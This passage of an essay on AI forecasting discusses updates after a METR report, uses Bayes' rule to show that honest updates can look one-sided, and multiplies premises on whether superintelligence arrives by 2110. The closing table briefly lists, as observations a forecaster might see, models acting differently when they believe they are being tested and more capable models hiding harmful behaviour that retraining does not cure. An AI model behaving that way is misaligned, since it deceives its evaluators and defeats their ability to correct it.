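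In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people were drawing from the same evidence. He considers it strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

### Whether people update in one direction only

Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should get shorter, but thought some people had gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also suspected that many were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months and people who had paid attention should have shortened their timelines earlier. If he is right, the size of the November shift partly reflects how outdated people's estimates were.

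Tadepalli went further and called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", saying that people react strongly to signs of fast progress and hardly at all to signs of slow progress.

This is unfair to some forecasters. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025, and in February Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress was running behind their own scenario. Ryan Greenblatt did something similar in August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He wrote that there had been good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, perhaps enough for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than the historical rate. The complaint may still apply to the wider audience, which keeps no record of its forecasts.

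Bayes' rule provides a test. Let N be the hypothesis that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and suppose someone gives it a 20 per cent chance. An evaluator then looks for an acceleration, which it has a 60 per cent chance of finding if N is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. The evidence E that it finds one is three times likelier if superintelligence is near, so

P(N | E) = 0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43.

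If the evaluator finds no acceleration, the chance falls to

0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.72 ≈ 0.11.

The evaluator has a 28 per cent chance of finding an acceleration and a 72 per cent chance of not finding one. Weighted by those chances, the revised estimates of 43 and 11 per cent average out to the original 20. A forecaster who would go up to 43 if the evaluator found an acceleration must therefore go down to 11 if the evaluator found none. Staying at 20 would mean updating in one direction only. The two moves don't have to be equally large, so an honest forecaster in this example sometimes goes up by 23 points and more often goes down by 9, which can easily look like bias.

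### Why the century figure moves less

The same evidence changes the chance of superintelligence by 2110 much less. Suppose the person in the example also gives a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives after the next ten years but by 2110, and a 20 per cent chance that it arrives later or never. Suppose also that the evidence is equally likely in both cases.

| Outcome | At first | After evidence three times likelier if it is near | After ten years without superintelligence |
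|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten years | 20% | 43% | 0% |
| Later, but by 2110 | 60% | 43% | 75% |
| Not by 2110 | 20% | 14% | 25% |
| By 2110 in total | 80% | 86% | 75% |

The evidence raises the ten-year estimate by 23 percentage points but the century estimate by only 6, because most of the probability added to the next ten years comes from later decades, which the century estimate already included. If superintelligence had not been built by 2036, the century estimate would fall by only 5 points, unless the failure to build it also revealed an obstacle that was likely to last.

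For the estimate over a century, the most useful evidence would help distinguish whether superintelligence will arrive late or never. A treaty with working inspections would be such evidence, and so would a skill that no method could teach an AI after decades of trying. METR's report contains little evidence about either.

### Multiplying the premises

The table combines estimates for the five premises of the feasibility claim from two hypothetical readers, one confident and one doubtful. The middle column gives the estimates that the evidence seems to support best. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the last column compares the logarithms of the two readers' estimates to show how much of their disagreement comes from each premise.

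| Premise | Confident | Middle | Doubtful | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2% |
| Unenhanced humans are capable enough | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 12% |
| It needs no friendliness theory | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8% |
| The inputs arrive within a century | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Nothing stops the work | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 18% |
| All five | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 100% |

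The premise about inputs accounts for most of the gap. The doubtful reader's 0.50 is close to what researchers' answers implied when AI Impacts asked them in 2023 about automating every occupation. If the doubtful reader accepted the confident reader's 0.97 on that premise alone, their overall estimate would rise from 0.28 to 0.54. Two people who disagree about the century claim should therefore probably first discuss whether AI can learn work that no program can check, because that is the main remaining doubt about the inputs.

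Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be well above a half. People rarely raise the probabilities of later steps enough to account for this, and every extra step they list lowers the result further.

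Suppose it is equally likely that AI is an easy problem, in which case each of the five premises has a 0.98 chance of being true, or a hard one, in which case each has a 0.8 chance. Someone who doesn't know which will give each premise 0.89, and multiplying five of those gives 0.56. The correct total is

0.5 × 0.98^5 + 0.5 × 0.8^5 ≈ 0.62.

The middle column should suffer less from this problem, because its figures already assume that the earlier premises are true. Another check is to compare the product with an estimate made in one step, such as the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than AGI but has ten more years, so a total of 0.70 is roughly in line with the panel's estimate and, if anything, slightly low.

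### Observations that would change the estimate

In the table, "up" and "down" refer to the chance that people build a superintelligence by 2110 without a friendliness theory. The last two rows concern the separate claim that such a superintelligence would be unfriendly.

| Observation | Premise it bears on | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists show that brains rely on a process that no machine can reproduce | Possibility | Sharply down |
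| AI systems choose research problems as well as the best scientists do | Human capability and inputs | Up |
| AI systems stop getting more capable until developers learn to keep their goals stable | No need for the theory | Down |
| Evaluators find that AI research is still accelerating at the end of 2027 | Inputs | Slightly up, but sharply up for the next ten years |
| A SAR exists for ten years and AI still can't match experts outside AI research | Inputs | Down |
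| Funding collapses and recovers within ten years | Inputs | Almost unchanged |
| The United States and China let inspectors monitor each other's AI chips and ban large training runs | Nothing stops the work | Down |
| Inspectors discover a secret project, and members leave the treaty | Nothing stops the work | Up |
| Ordinary computers can train models that once needed a data centre | Inputs and nothing stops the work | Up, because a ban becomes harder to enforce |
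| Congress requires approval before a company releases a model | Nothing stops the work | Almost unchanged |
| Models behave equally well whether or not they think somebody is testing them | Unfriendliness | Danger down |
| More capable models hide harmful behaviour better, and retraining doesn't cure it | Unfriendliness | Danger up |
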